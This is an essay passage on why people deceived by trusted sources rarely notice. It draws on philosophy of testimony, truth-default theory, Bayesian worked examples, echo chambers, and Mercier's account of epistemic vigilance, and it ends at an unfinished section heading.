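# Why people who have been fooled seldom notice, and how to check the sources one trusts

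## What it means to be fooled by a source one trusts

People get most of their beliefs about the world from other people, and from the books, institutions and instruments that other people make. Sometimes one of these sources deceives them. They usually don't notice, because the false report arrives in the same way as the true ones and seems just as well founded. Philosophers have argued for centuries over what entitles a hearer to trust a speaker. Psychologists have tested how well people spot lies, fraud researchers have tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, and historians of intelligence have described agencies that kept relying on agents controlled by the other side. They all face the practical question of whether someone with a dishonest source could tell.

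A source here means any person, publication, institution or instrument whose reports someone uses to form beliefs. This includes a thermometer, which has no intentions but which someone can tamper with.

### Deception, error and the failed lie

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause that person to hold a false belief. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), where deceiving someone requires succeeding but lying does not. Suppose Sophie knows she got homework today but tells Nicole that she didn't, and Nicole doesn't believe her. Sophie has lied, but she has only tried to deceive Nicole. A lie can also fail to deceive when it is believed. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he thinks is false. They believe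 him, but the comrade happens to be there, so their belief is true and the prisoner has not deceived them about where the comrade is.

A trusted source can also mislead by honest error. If Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, Paul acquires a false belief, and to him the error may look just like deceit. Philosophers disagree about what to call this. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, writing in 1977, allowed that deception can be unintentional, but many others, including Thomas Carson, use "deceive" only for intentional cases and "mislead" for both kinds. The narrower usage is more helpful for deciding how to check a source, because a mistaken source has no particular reason to interfere with a check, while a deceiver may hide records, arrange corroboration or learn which questions the hearer tends to ask.

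A source can deceive someone without saying anything false. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. Philosophers call this paltering, and if John comes away believing that she has not seen Valentino, Mary has deceived him without lying. People can also deceive without words. A householder who wants to catch a thief, for example, might pack a bag as though going on holiday. A person can also deceive someone by keeping them in a false belief they would otherwise have given up. This matters a lot with trusted sources, because a long-running fraud needs its victims to go on believing. It is less clear that merely leaving someone ignorant counts as deception, since a person who has not heard about an earthquake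 lacks a true belief but need not hold a false one.

Self-deception, where deceiver and target are the same person, has puzzles of its own and is a separate subject.

### Suspecting, discovering, admitting

A deception is undetected as long as its target still holds the false belief and does not know of the deceit. Three different events can follow, and people often confuse them.

Schwarz and Lee (2019) define suspicion as a state of doubt that leads people to wonder whether things are what they seem. Their examples are a salesman's praise of an expensive gadget, a colleague's compliment just before a request for a favour, and the faint perfume on a husband's jacket after a conference. People may be suspicious when no one has deceived them, as when the colleague's compliment was sincere. They may also look into the matter, find nothing and go back to trusting a source that was lying all along.

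To discover a deceit, the target has to learn both that the belief was false and that the source meant to produce it. A person can learn the first without the second. An investor whose fund collapses soon learns that the reported profits did not exist, but may blame the market or an incompetent manager and never find out that somebody invented them. A person can also discover a deceit without having suspected it, for example from a police letter.

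Admitting that one was fooled means telling others, and even psychologists who study deception have difficulty finding out what people noticed. Experimental psychologists often mislead participants about the purpose of a study, and some later ask whether anything seemed strange, using questions called suspicion probes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?* describes a 2023 review by Daniel Barrett, Steven Neuberg and Carol Luce of 1,130 studies published between 2000 and 2022 in a leading journal of social psychology. Three quarters of the studies involved some deception, and only 13% of those reported using a probe. Nobody has systematically validated the probes either. Olivier Klein, a psychologist in Brussels, points out that participants who have guessed a study's hypothesis do not always say so. David Chester, of Virginia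 Commonwealth University, worries that the question itself can make participants suspicious in hindsight when they were not suspicious during the study.

So people who answer "no" to such a question may be hiding a suspicion, while others may answer "yes" only because the question prompted them. Outside the laboratory, a survey that asks people whether anyone has ever defrauded them has a similar problem, because it misses those who never discovered the fraud and some who did but are too embarrassed to say so.

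### Why so much rests on other people's word

In philosophy, "testimony" covers anything learned from what others say or write, not just statements in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that testimony happens whenever one person tells something to another. People learn their own date of birth this way, along with nearly everything they believe about history, medicine and distant countries. Anyone who checks one of these beliefs will usually consult another source.

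How much a source deserves this trust depends partly on its reliability, which is the share of its reports on a given kind of question that are true. The definition specifies the kind of question because a source can be reliable on one subject and not on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends, who are probably very reliable about what music they like, though some are much less reliable about politics. Reliability also differs from honesty, since an honest source with bad information will often be wrong, while a dishonest one can still be right most of the time. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought dishonest people were normally reliable in this sense, and wrote in *The Philosophy of Reid* that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for each lie. Taken literally, that is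 a reliability of about 99%, but a hearer who knew only that figure could not tell which report was the lie.

A second source can help if it is independent of the first, meaning that, given the truth, an error by one does not make the same error by the other more likely. Two newspapers that print the same agency's dispatch are not independent, because if the agency is wrong, both papers are wrong too.

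The two classic accounts of what entitles a hearer to believe what somebody says come from David Hume and his contemporary Reid. In 1973 the philosopher C. A. J. Coady gave them their modern labels, reductionism and anti-reductionism (now more often called non-reductionism).

Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only with independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that trust in testimony has no foundation except experience of "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". He said people have found that others mostly remember well, incline to truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. Experience also teaches people to doubt witnesses who contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist too violently. Modern reductionists add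 that the evidence for a speaker's reliability must not ultimately rest on testimony. This condition is hard to meet, because someone who checks Alice by asking Bill may then have to ask Carly about Bill, and few people have the time or means to confirm much for themselves. It also seems to leave three-year-olds with no right to believe their parents. Some reductionists reply that the hearer needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion, but a traveller asking a stranger for directions may not have even that.

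Non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason for doubt. Reid thought that nature gave people two matching dispositions, one to speak the truth and one to believe what they hear, so that judgment is "by nature inclined to the side of belief". Psychologists now measure a similar tendency, called truth bias. Reid's best argument is that children's trust plainly starts out unlimited and is reduced by experience, whereas trust that came from reasoning and experience would be weakest in infancy and grow with age. He also thought that people could not live by requiring reasons before they believed, since most could not find reasons for a thousandth of what others tell them. Critics answer that this permits gullibility. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) describes the view she opposes as a right to believe an arbitrary speaker just because the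 speaker has asserted something, without trying to judge how likely such assertions are to be true. Such a right would let a reader accept whatever an anonymous blogger writes, unless the reader happened to have evidence against it.

Few philosophers today hold Hume's position in full, and there are many mixed views. On one of them, adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, but young children do not. In *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, Faulkner (2002) disputes a premise that Reid's argument needs, that hearers mostly lack reasons for accepting what they hear. He imagines a doctor telling him that his pains are only malaise. He believes it at once, without any inference. If he later learned that the doctor had fabricated his qualifications, he would drop the belief and seek a second opinion. This shows that "he is a qualified doctor" had been among his reasons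 from the start, though he never spelled it out.

Faulkner also distinguishes reasons, which the believer takes to support the belief, from evidence, which has to be true. The charlatan's patient has the same reason for believing the diagnosis as a real doctor's patient, but it is false and so is not evidence. This is also why a hearer can meet Hume's or Reid's standard and still be fooled. A deceiver can build up an honest record of the kind Hume would have the hearer consult, and can avoid raising the doubts that would cancel Reid's default.

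### Weighing a sign of deceit

Some signs should change a hearer's mind about a source and others should not, and there is a standard way to tell them apart. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how probable it is if the source is deceiving the hearer, divided by how probable it is if the source is not. The rule for using it, one of the forms of Bayes' theorem set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), is a single multiplication:

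new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

In an example with invented numbers, 10 of every 100 used-car sellers are hiding a serious fault. Of those 10, 60% refuse to let the buyer's own mechanic look at the car. Of the 90 honest sellers, 20% also refuse, because they are impatient or have someone else coming. A refusal is therefore three times as likely from a deceiver as from an honest seller, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. But of the 24 sellers who refuse, 6 are deceivers and 18 are honest, so a refusal raises the probability of deceit from 10% to only 25%, and the seller is still probably honest.

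If the seller agrees to the inspection, the ratio is 40/80, or one half. The odds of deceit fall to 1 to 18, a probability of a little over 5%, before the mechanic opens the bonnet.

Suppose that the seller has a frank, friendly manner, as do 90% of deceivers and 90% of honest sellers. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the manner is no evidence of whether the seller is honest, even if it greatly reassures the buyer. The same would be true if both figures were 99%.

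### Would I know?

The main question for anyone who depends on a source is whether they would know if it had fooled them. This is separate from whether it has fooled them, because even someone whose source is entirely honest might be unable to tell if it weren't.

There are four main answers to whether a person fooled by a trusted source would know it. The first is that they would not, because a successful deception leaves them as confident as an honest report would have, with no sign of the difference. The second is that they probably would, because people watch their sources more carefully than their critics suppose, and most attempts to deceive either fail or are discovered. The third is that people who are fooled cannot tell, but people who are not fooled can still know that they are not. The fourth is that assurance has to come from outside the source, since no source can vouch for itself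 or, as Reid put it, nobody sensible ever thought of "taking a man's own word for his honesty".

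## The view that a fooled person cannot tell

The American journalist Kathryn Schulz argues in *Being Wrong* (2010) that holding a false belief feels just like holding a true one. People feel surprise or embarrassment when they discover a mistake, but by then they no longer hold the false belief. Nobody can sincerely say "I am wrong" about something they still believe, because seeing that a belief is false means ceasing to believe it. Schulz calls this condition error-blindness.

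The view applies to honest mistakes as much as to deceptions. It also allows that people hold many beliefs with some unease, which can be a useful warning. But how sure people feel depends largely on the evidence they seem to have, and a deceiver supplies much of that evidence. Faulkner's patient is as sure of the charlatan's diagnosis as he would be of a real doctor's. If people feel just as sure when a source deceives them as when it is honest, then feeling sure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of whether the source is honest.

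A listener could still find the falsehood by looking for it. But according to the best-known theory of how people deal with lies, they seldom look without a prompt.

### Belief as the default

Timothy Levine, who studies communication at the University of Oklahoma, built truth-default theory on the idea that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, he argues, it does not occur to them that they might be hearing a lie. This goes further than truth bias, which affects people's judgments when they consider whether a statement is true, because a hearer in the default state makes no such judgment. In *When to believe lies*, Levine mentions a book as his own, then says most readers will not have wondered whether he really wrote it until he raised the question.

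Levine first encountered truth bias as a graduate student, in a 1990 experiment with Steven McCornack. They found that even participants they had made suspicious believed more often than they doubted. At first he attributed the bias to lazy thinking. He later decided it was useful, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would hardly work if listeners had to assess every remark.

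The default is hard to observe in an experiment, because a researcher who asks "Is this person lying?" has already put the idea into the participant's head. People who are asked this answer correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that people who aren't asked spot almost no lies as they hear them. His favourite example is the confederate, an assistant who poses as an ordinary participant in a psychology experiment. Levine says that real participants almost never suspect confederates. This is an experienced researcher's impression, not a measured rate, since few studies ask participants whether they were suspicious. Confederates can also pass easily, because most participants have little reason to care who is sitting next to them.

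Levine's 2014 summary of the theory lists five main kinds of trigger. A competent deceiver can do something about each of them.

- The hearer sees a motive for lying. The deceiver can hide what there is to gain, or give up something small first, like a salesman who advises against the most expensive model.
- The speaker seems shifty. Levine finds manner a poor guide, since some liars are smooth and some honest people are awkward. A smooth liar has nothing to fix, and an awkward one can write instead of speaking.
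- The story does not hang together. The deceiver can keep it short and rehearse it.
- The story conflicts with something the hearer knows. The deceiver can tell the truth about whatever the hearer is able to check, and lie only about the rest.
- Somebody else warns the hearer. The deceiver can discredit that person in advance.

A deception may survive even when a trigger makes someone suspicious. On Levine's account, a suspicious hearer looks for evidence and may go back to believing if they don't find enough. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes an experiment in which participants judged three statements about sexual harassment. Most of those who had no further information believed all three. Learning of a possible motive to lie made participants more doubtful in general, but not when the statement was of high quality. So a hearer can believe a well-made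 false story even when they know what the liar stands to gain.

Deceivers also exploit habits that usually serve people well. In *Con science*, Williams (2023) interviewed the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, who wrote a book on why people get taken in. Simons said that it is sensible to rely on familiar people and trust what is consistent, and that deceivers imitate familiarity and consistency for that reason. Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, found most of his investors among people who already knew him.

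Some psychologists don't accept that belief is a default. They think hearers go by what is usual when they lack better evidence. Hearers therefore lean towards belief when most statements are true and the outward signs of lying are mostly poor, but towards disbelief where lying is common. The default may also be weaker online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. But these findings mostly concern material that people have no special reason to trust. When a source has earned someone's trust and nothing looks wrong, both theories predict that the person will believe it.

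### Twelve quiet months

A deceiver who still has someone's trust must already have got past whatever checks that person makes. So when someone defends a source by saying that nothing has looked wrong in years of use, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would have been to notice a deceiver.

Suppose a source has a 5% chance of being deceptive. This number and those in the table are invented. An alarm is anything that makes the user wonder about a source, such as a contradiction, a late payment or a missing document. Honest sources cause alarms too, because honest people also lose documents. The table gives the chance of an alarm in any one month, the chance of twelve months without one, and the chance that a source is deceptive after twelve months without an alarm, if all deceivers are of the kind named.

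| Kind of source | Alarm in a given month | Twelve quiet months | Chance of deception afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3% | 0.97¹² = 69.4% | – |
| Skilled deceiver | 4% | 0.96¹² = 61.3% | 4.4% |
| Clumsy deceiver | 30% | 0.70¹² = 1.4% | 0.1% |

The last column comes from the multiplication rule for odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, or 0.0526. For a skilled deceiver, the likelihood ratio of a quiet year is 61.3 divided by 69.4, which is 0.883. The new odds are 0.0526 × 0.883 = 0.0465, or a probability of about 4.4%. For a clumsy deceiver the ratio is only 0.02, which brings the probability down to about 0.1%. (The calculation assumes that an alarm in one month makes an alarm in the next no more or less likely.)

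So a year without an alarm nearly rules out a clumsy deceiver but barely changes the odds of a skilled one. The odds of clumsy deception halve after a little over two months without an alarm, while the odds of skilled deception take about 67 months, or five and a half years, to halve. Lowering the chance of skilled deception from 5% to 1% would take more than thirteen years without an alarm, and fewer than one in a hundred honest sources would go that long without one.

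An alarm would not help much against skilled deceivers either. They cause alarms only a third more often than honest sources do, so a single alarm raises the chance of deception from 5% to 6.6%. If deceivers are clumsy, it raises the chance to 34%.

People usually don't know which kind of deceiver they might face. Suppose that of 10,000 sources, 9,500 are honest, 250 are skilled deceivers and 250 are clumsy ones. After a year, about 6,590 honest sources have caused no alarm, along with 153 skilled deceivers and 3 clumsy ones. The chance that a quiet source is deceptive has fallen from 5% to 2.3%, almost entirely because nearly all the clumsy deceivers have caused alarm. Most of the deceivers left are skilled, so a second quiet year lowers the chance only to 2.0%.

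This is also why experience of catching liars can mislead. Chabris told Williams that the senders of "Nigerian prince" emails, which promise a fortune in return for a small payment, do not care that 99% of recipients delete or never see them, because they need only a few replies. Somebody who has deleted a hundred of these emails has good evidence that they can spot that kind of fraud, but very little evidence about whether they would notice a dishonest accountant.

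A deceiver might even cause fewer alarms than an honest source. Real businesses have bad months and real witnesses forget things, while someone who invents the figures can leave the bad months out. If skilled deceivers caused an alarm in only 2% of months, twelve quiet months would raise the chance of deception from 5% to 5.6%, even as they made the user more comfortable.

### Critics who seem to prove the source right

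Someone who knows better may warn the user about the source. Such a warning is one of Levine's triggers, and how well it works depends on what the user already thinks of the person giving it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two situations that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear certain voices because their network leaves them out, perhaps by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who care mostly about opera, ballet and avant-garde art. He would be well informed about the New York art scene but might miss the news that his country was sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members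 and requires members to share certain core beliefs, including those that justify the gap.

Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble has no particular reason to dismiss outsiders, so hearing the missing information may be enough to burst the bubble. In an echo chamber, the same information comes from people whom the member already considers dishonest or malicious. Nguyen draws on a study by Jamieson and Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly attacked the mainstream media and explained every opposing view to his audience in terms that attacked both the view and the character of anyone who held it. Trust in insiders and distrust of outsiders then strengthen each other, because insiders keep saying that outsiders are unreliable, and members who believe this don't let outsiders' rebuttals lower their trust in insiders. Nguyen thinks members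 are unlikely to detect their situation from inside. Even good habits, such as preferring reputable sources, may lead them further astray, because they learned from the group which sources are reputable.

In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), Endre Begby, another philosopher, describes one way a speaker can bring this about. The speaker tells hearers about contrary evidence in advance, and suggests that it is misleading or that he has already taken it into account. The basic form is "my opponents will tell you that *q*; but I say *p*". *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer 2024) repeats one of Begby's examples, from the television host Bill O'Reilly in 2015. O'Reilly said that wages had fallen under President Obama, predicted that Obama would blame the recession he inherited, and told viewers that the real causes were machines replacing people and the high cost of doing business. A viewer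 who later heard Obama mention the recession would have been expecting it.

Suppose Ann is 80% sure of something a broadcaster has told her, and then a newspaper warns that it is false. She thinks the newspaper would publish such a warning 80% of the time if the claim were false and 20% of the time if it were true. The warning is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so her confidence falls from 80% to 50%.

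Now suppose the broadcaster warned her beforehand that this newspaper denies everything he says. If she believes him, she expects a denial 90% of the time whether his claim is true or false, so reading one leaves her 80% sure, as before. He might also have persuaded her that the newspaper attacks hardest when he is closest to the truth. If she expects a denial 90% of the time when he is right and only 60% when he is wrong, a denial raises her confidence to about 86%.

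Ann has applied the rule correctly each time. Only her estimates of how the newspaper behaves have changed, and she took those from the broadcaster.

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer like Ann is being reasonable. Begby argues that she can be, since whatever entitles her to trust a speaker about a claim usually entitles her to trust the speaker's view of the evidence for it. Butzer thinks the warning only changes *when* the hearer should take the disagreement into account. Suppose a stranger tells you that it is 2 PM but warns you that others may say 4 PM. You should become less sure that it is 2 PM, because you have just learned that people disagree. When somebody else then says 4 PM, it would be absurd to trust the stranger more for having predicted it. In Butzer's view, Ann should likewise have lost some confidence as soon as the broadcaster told her that the newspaper would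 contradict him.

Butzer discusses a related objection from Thomas Kelly. If two equally good experts each warn a hearer against the other, and a coin toss decides which expert the hearer meets first, it would be irrational for the hearer to side with the one they met first. Begby accepts this but replies that his case is different, because the hearer has good reason to trust one speaker and knows nothing about the other. Butzer answers that the unknown speaker's disagreement should still count at least a little from the moment the hearer learns of it.

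Butzer seems right that predicting criticism earns a speaker no credit. Critics attack false claims as well as unpopular true ones, so the prediction is very safe, and a liar can make it as confidently as anyone. But this does little to help people who already trust the wrong source. Butzer accepts that pre-emption persuades people, and that listeners who already think very highly of a speaker can discount the critics without making any mistake in probability. Whether they are reasonable then depends on whether they had good reasons for that opinion, and a skilled deceiver will have tried to give them some.

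The warning is not in itself a sign of deceit either. *Evidential Preemption* also describes honest uses, where it guides people who cannot assess all the evidence themselves, as when a doctor warns a patient about miracle cures on the internet. Begby (2022) goes further in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, arguing that where misinformation is common and groups are hostile to each other, keeping to a trusted circle may be a person's best defence against deception. He points out that if disagreement from people one respects is a reason to be less sure, their agreement should be a reason to be more sure. Hales (2025) describes in *How to Build an Epistemic Echo Chamber* how members grow more confident because the group agrees, which hardens the group's view and makes them more confident still, until everyone is completely convinced. If this is right, a person can reason quite well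 and still end up in an echo chamber.

### How a manipulator comes to look trustworthy

Pre-emption works best on people who already trust the speaker. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, describes how manipulators can win that trust, even from people who are neither especially gullible nor closed-minded. Porter starts from a well-known analysis of research on trust, which found that people look for someone with ability, goodwill towards them, and principles they find acceptable. A manipulator can produce evidence of all three.

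The manipulator first persuades people that there is a danger they must not ignore, so that they start looking for a guide. The manipulator then has to seem able to guide them, and one good way to do this is to invite them to check a claim. In 2015 the American broadcaster and conspiracy theorist Alex Jones claimed that the US government had used bombs that turn people gay on its own troops. He told new listeners to search for "pentagon tested gay bomb". Those who did would find the BBC, the *Guardian* and *New Scientist* reporting that the Pentagon had taken an interest in such a weapon. None of these reports supported the claim that anyone had used one. But the listeners had found something surprising in respectable outlets that almost matched what Jones said, and might well conclude that he knew things other people didn't.

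The Flat Earth Society offers a calculation that people can do themselves, meant to show that nobody on a round Earth could photograph Chicago from the Michigan shore. The society then produces such a photograph. The arithmetic may be correct, but it leaves out that air can bend light over the horizon. In both cases people do check something, but they go wrong because somebody else chose what they should check.

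Some manipulators inflate their credentials. Porter gives the example of Robert Malone, a doctor who did early work on the mRNA technology later used in vaccines and has since claimed to have invented it. Others say that credentials don't matter and that people should think for themselves. Manipulators try to show goodwill by flattering their audience as the only people clever enough to see the truth, or by saying that they are fighting to protect the audience. They try to show principle by taking up political causes the audience already supports and telling emotional stories about their own sacrifices.

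Once someone trusts a manipulator, correcting individual claims may achieve little. Porter imagines Beth, who trusts Jones's site InfoWars and then reads a BBC report that contradicts it. She keeps her belief and thinks less of the BBC, much as a BBC reader would dismiss a Facebook post that contradicted the BBC. Porter therefore recommends challenging the manipulator's apparent goodwill and principles instead of disputing the facts.

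Porter bases this account on published research and well-chosen examples, and does not measure how many competent people fall for such methods. Plenty of people have heard Jones and not believed him. The research on corrections is also less bleak than Beth's story. Porter cites work in which fact-checking weakened false beliefs, though in other work it was less effective when people found the source of the false claim credible. The account does explain how somebody can look for the right kinds of evidence, find them, and still end up trusting a manipulator.

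### Being unable to tell and being fooled

A quiet record is therefore little comfort when one is worried about a skilled deceiver. But in the twelve-month example, a source that has been quiet for a year has a better than 95% chance of being honest even when every deceiver is skilled, so one can't conclude that a source is probably deceptive just because one would never know if it were.

That figure depends mostly on the 5% assumed at the start. Someone who began with a 0.5% chance of deception would end the year at about 0.44%, and someone who began at 50% would end it at about 47%. A year in which nothing seems wrong changes either estimate only a little, because it is weak evidence that no skilled deceiver is at work. Levine thinks that people hardly ever notice lies without a prompt, but also that they are mostly right to believe what they hear, because most of it is honest.

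The argument also depends on how skilled deceivers are. The skilled deceiver in the example caused an alarm in 4% of months, against 3% for an honest source, and had to keep that up all year. If most real deceivers cause alarms much more often, a year without alarms is good evidence that a source is honest. How many deceivers are skilled and how many are caught early are matters of fact that the argument takes for granted. Some philosophers also object that what a fooled person cannot tell is no guide to what other people can know, just as a dreamer's confusion does not show that people who are awake cannot know they are awake.

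## The view that people are vigilant and most deception fails

The opposing view is that few deceivers are skilled enough to go unnoticed for long, because the people they target check what they hear more carefully than they seem to. The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier defends this view. His *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) rejects a tradition, from ancient Greece through Marxism to some modern social psychology, that portrays people as far too ready to defer to others and accept harmful messages.

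### Checking the claim and checking the speaker

Mercier builds on *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a paper he co-wrote. Epistemic vigilance is their name for a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also keep track of where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and become more careful when somebody behaves oddly. A vigilant person can therefore trust others a great deal, though not blindly.

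Part of the checking concerns what the speaker says. To understand a remark, a hearer has to call up some of what they already know about its subject, and this may reveal a contradiction. Suppose you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you will either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, depending on which you were less sure of. This check uses only the few beliefs that the conversation has already brought to mind, so it takes little effort but can miss a lie that some other belief would have exposed.

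Listeners also check whether a speaker knows the truth about the subject (competence) and intends to share it (benevolence). Both can vary with the circumstances. Joan, for example, may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging each case separately is hard, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In one experiment, participants saw faces for a tenth of a second and judged how trustworthy they looked. Their judgments correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. People evidently look for signs of trustworthiness at once, but the experiment did not test whether they read them correctly.

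Children begin checking what they are told at an early age. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and have been right before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. These findings fit poorly with Reid's view that children's trust starts out unlimited.

Sperber and colleagues accept that it is hard to spot a liar from their behaviour, even for trained professionals and even when the liar is three years old. But they disagree with truth-default theory about what hearers do before anything looks wrong. They ask how people who start to check only when something makes them suspicious could recognise it without already being vigilant.

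They also question a well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, which seemed to show that people automatically believe what they read. Participants read statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Those who were distracted when that word appeared later tended to remember false statements as true. But participants had no reason to care whether a monishna is a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter more, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic belief. So people may check more carefully when the answer matters to them, although neither experiment involved a source that participants had come to trust.

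### Why gullible listeners would stop listening

Mercier's main theoretical argument, which he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague, is evolutionary. He explained it in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Senders must benefit from communication on average, or they would evolve to stop sending messages. Receivers must benefit on average too, or they would evolve to ignore messages, much as animals that live in dark caves may lose their sight. Humans rely on communication far more than other apes do, even though people's interests often conflict, so something must keep the messages they accept mostly beneficial. Mercier thinks it is the hearers' ability to reject harmful ones.

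Some gazelles use a signal that is hard to fake, jumping on the spot when wild dogs are hunting them. A sick or injured gazelle could not do this, so the jumping is a reliable sign that the animal would outrun the dogs. A human foetus has no reliable way to show how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more from its mother, and she produces large amounts to resist, so neither gains anything. Talk is also easy to fake, and in Mercier's view people can safely listen to it only because they check it. Chimpanzees, which have less reason to trust each other, usually ignore a person who points to help them find something.

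This argument requires only that receivers benefit on average, so it doesn't show that most deception fails. Suppose each true message benefits the receiver by 1 and each lie they believe harms them by 10 (both numbers are invented). Someone who believes everything still gains overall as long as fewer than one message in eleven is a lie. If 5 messages in 100 are lies, the receiver gains 95 and loses 50, even though every lie succeeded.

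A defender of this view could reply that if every lie worked, people would lie more often, until listening was no longer worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues say that most communication is honest partly because vigilant hearers give people fewer chances to gain by lying. That is plausible, but fear of later discovery could also keep people honest, even if hearers noticed nothing at the time. And the few lies people still tell may be the ones they have good reason to expect will work.

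### Persuaders who persuade few people

Mercier also points to how little professional persuaders achieve. In Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, he describes a study of similar American television markets in which doubling a company's advertising budget raised its sales by about 1% on average. Propaganda also fails when people don't trust its source. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, which excerpts a podcast interview, he says the German government tried to discredit the BBC during the Second World War because Germans no longer believed the government's propaganda.

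He thinks people more often trust too little than too much. When participants in an experiment estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then see another person's estimate, they move only about a third of the way towards it on average, though they should move halfway if the other person is equally well informed.

Mercier thinks many popular errors do not come from persuasion. He told 80,000 Hours that about a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of Galen, the ancient physician whose authority is usually given as the reason European doctors bled patients for centuries. People seem to find it natural that a sick body contains something bad that has to come out, and learned theories came later to justify this. If so, Galen did not have to persuade anyone. But the example also shows how easily people accept a false claim that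 fits their intuitions, and a deceiver can choose claims of that kind.

The evidence on advertising has other limits. Even a 1% rise in sales can be worth a lot of money to a large company. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book quotes his explanation that adverts can be profitable without really persuading anyone, because rival brands of milk or toothpaste are so alike that a small nudge determines which one people buy. The reviewer agrees that following such a nudge isn't gullible, but thinks it gives manipulators an opportunity.

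People seldom trust advertisers and propagandists. Mercier himself says that people who see an advert know little about the advertiser's competence, suspect a conflict of interest and have no time to hear a proper argument. The failure of most adverts is therefore weak evidence that people would notice dishonesty in someone they trust, such as a family accountant.

### Repeating a claim without relying on it

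The philosopher Neil Levy (2025) argues in *Betting on Scams* that many survey answers that seem to show belief in absurd things are insincere. He notes that 10% of Americans say they believe the Earth is flat. After Donald Trump's first inauguration, researchers showed people photographs of the crowds there and at Barack Obama's first inauguration, and asked which showed more people. A substantial minority of Trump voters chose the picture of Trump's crowd, which was visibly smaller. Levy thinks they could see this and were expressing support for the president.

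Other people answer carelessly or as a joke. In a 2020 US government survey, 4% of respondents said they were drinking household cleaners or gargling with them to prevent COVID-19. If 4% of Americans had really done this, hospitals would have been overwhelmed. A larger survey then checked for unreliable respondents and found that almost everyone who reported swallowing cleaners had also failed an attention check or claimed something impossible or very unlikely, such as having died of a heart attack. The rest said they had ticked the wrong box or swallowed the cleaner by accident.

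Some people may sincerely repeat an absurd claim without acting on it. Millions of Americans said they believed that senior Democrats were running a paedophile ring from a pizza restaurant in Washington, but only two or three of them did anything about it. One went there with a rifle to free the children he believed were held there. Mercier calls beliefs that have little effect on behaviour *reflective*, and those that guide it *intuitive*. An employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet, while people who claim that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 do so openly, with little sign of fear.

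This is a reasonable account of many survey answers, but it could become impossible to test if beliefs that people don't act on never count as evidence of gullibility and those they do act on always count as rare exceptions. Levy therefore looks at people who lost a lot of money to scammers with implausible stories.

One of them, Eve, was lonely and in poor health when she met "Michael" on a dating app. He said he was a soldier in South Sudan, sent her a picture of a box of gold bars, and asked for £5,000 to ship them to England. She refused, but sent him smaller amounts, and later £1,200 towards a journey to join her. Then he claimed someone had stolen his passport at Tel Aviv airport. Finally, supposed kidnappers threatened to kill him unless she paid about £10,000. She went to the police, who showed her where the photographs of "Michael" really came from.

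Levy admits that some victims are credulous, and that scammers may tell unlikely stories to put off everyone else. But he thinks that people like Eve are often gambling on a story they consider probably false. A lottery ticket offers a chance of future wealth, whereas Eve could hope that she *already* had a loving partner. Levy suggests that people find it so rewarding to imagine that something may already be true that they will bet far more on it than on a lottery with similar odds. He proposes an experiment in which a partner known to lie some of the time tells players that they have already won some money. If Levy is right, the players will bet more on this being true than on the turn of a card with the same odds.

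This ingenious idea does not fit Eve's behaviour very well. She reported a kidnapping to the police, so she probably believed there had been one, and she realised that "Michael" was a fraud only when the police showed her the evidence. She may have doubted him for months and still believed too much of what he said.

### Lies that a biased source won't tell

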